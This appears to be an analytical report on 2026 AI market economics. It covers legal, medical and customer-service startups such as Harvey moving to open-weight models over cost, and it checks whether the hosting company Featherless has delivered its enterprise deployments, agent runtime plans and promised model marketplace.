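Startups that built their products on closed models had a strong reason to switch to open ones in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June. This means the direct cost of providing its service rose from about 50 cents to $1.50 for each dollar of revenue.

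The cause was heavier use. After Harvey updated its AI agents in March, its customers used them much more, and the company says its token use rose twentyfold over the year. OpenAI and Anthropic charge businesses for that use on top of their subscription fees. In August Harvey released its own model, made by further training Moonshot's Kimi K3, and its gross margin became positive again.

The new model may not be the only cause of the improvement, since Harvey also changed how it used AI in other ways. Unnamed people gave Bloomberg the margin figures, and Harvey declined to comment. Anthropic has told investors that Harvey still needs its Opus model for the hardest tasks.

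Other companies are making similar changes. Abridge is building a medical model on open weights from Nvidia, and Decagon, which automates customer service, sends 80% of queries to its own models. Besides cost, these companies worry that a supplier of closed models could drop them. In September, OpenAI moved to end its contract with the coding company Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor.

Open models have also become good enough for more of this work. Cheah, who sells access to GLM 5.2, told Stan that it runs at "close to frontier quality". Mozilla estimates a four-month gap between the best open and closed models, which supports his claim. If Anthropic is right about Harvey, the gap still matters for the hardest tasks.

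Cheah compares this with databases, where companies once relied on Oracle and Microsoft and now widely use free alternatives. He told Stan that the open products were often six years or more behind. He expects open AI to overtake closed AI eventually, but not in 2026.

### Does the demand reach rarely used models?

Most of it seems to go to a few large models that every major host offers. When Baseten joined Hugging Face's list of providers in August 2026, Hugging Face (2026) highlighted Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2, all of which Featherless sells. Together AI and Fireworks sell DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Featherless does, and DeepInfra uses the same model as the example in its instructions. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, is also one of the 18 providers on Hugging Face's list, so Featherless competes there with the maker of a model it hosts.

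Harvey and Decagon want specialised models, as Airbus Ventures predicted when it invested, but each wants one or a few private models that it can use heavily all day. Customers like these can keep their own GPUs busy, so they gain little from sharing them with thousands of other models. Featherless can serve them with dedicated machines, but so can Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten.

The figures for rare models are much less encouraging. If Featherless's Hugging Face requests follow the pattern Cheah described to Latka for the whole service, fewer than 100 models receive half of them. The other half, about 627,000 a month, would be spread over some 30,000 models, so each would get about 21 requests a month, or less than one a day. Hot-swapping lets Featherless serve such models cheaply, but each can bring in only a little money.

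Cheah told Stan that his grandmother speaks seven languages, none of them English or Chinese, and that Featherless hosts well over a thousand models covering hundreds of languages. Speakers of a small language may have no other host for a model in that language. But it is hard to build a large business on them, because each model serves few people and the big general models may learn their languages too.

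### Has Featherless carried out its April plans?

Featherless now sells the enterprise deployments it promised. By the summer of 2026 a business could rent a private GLM 5.2 machine, and AI Engineer's August description of the company lists dedicated GPUs with engineering support. There is less evidence that many businesses have bought them. Featherless's best example involves an unnamed telecommunications company, and the startup's security audit will not finish until 2027, which may put off cautious buyers.

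This part of the business needs the least outside capital because each customer's fee pays for the GPUs it uses. According to Latka's profile, Featherless looks for companies that spend at least $100,000 a month on closed models. A machine rented out at $7,592 a month brings in about $91,000 a year. To get from its April revenue to its target of $10 million a year through these machines alone, Featherless would have to rent out 44 to 77 more. Those machines would contain 176 to 308 GPUs, well within the number that $20 million can rent.

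Featherless has partly delivered the agent runtime. Its July 2026 service description lists two paid plans. Agent Standard costs $100 a month and provides one agent with permanent storage and a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can run programs without harming anything outside. Agent Pro costs $200 and adds a larger sandbox, web browsing, and up to 256,000 tokens of context. The browser feature may be the web agent that Featherless, in older documentation, called the world's most reliable and promised to turn into a product.

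The runtime itself may not be open, however. Chowdhry calls it an "open-source agent runtime", but AI Engineer describes a managed runtime *for* open-source agents, starting with OpenClaw, an AI assistant made by other developers. If AI Engineer is right, Featherless is selling a hosted service, and customers can move the agent elsewhere but not the runtime. It is also unclear whether Featherless kept the two plans when it switched to charging by the token later that summer. On the estimates above, one nonstop request to a GLM model costs Featherless roughly $70 to $140 a month, so a flat $100 would leave little or no profit on an agent that ran all day.

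Of Featherless's plans, only the marketplace has no visible result. SiliconANGLE reported in April that the company would launch a dedicated marketplace for fine-tuned and specialised open models, but neither the July service description nor AI Engineer's August account mentions it. Customers can already find and use such models in the catalogue. A marketplace would normally also let the models' makers set a price and receive a share of the revenue, which would give them a reason to publish on Featherless first. Fal already has similar arrangements in video. It works with model makers to fine-tune their models, and some of these deals involve licence payments or splitting the revenue.
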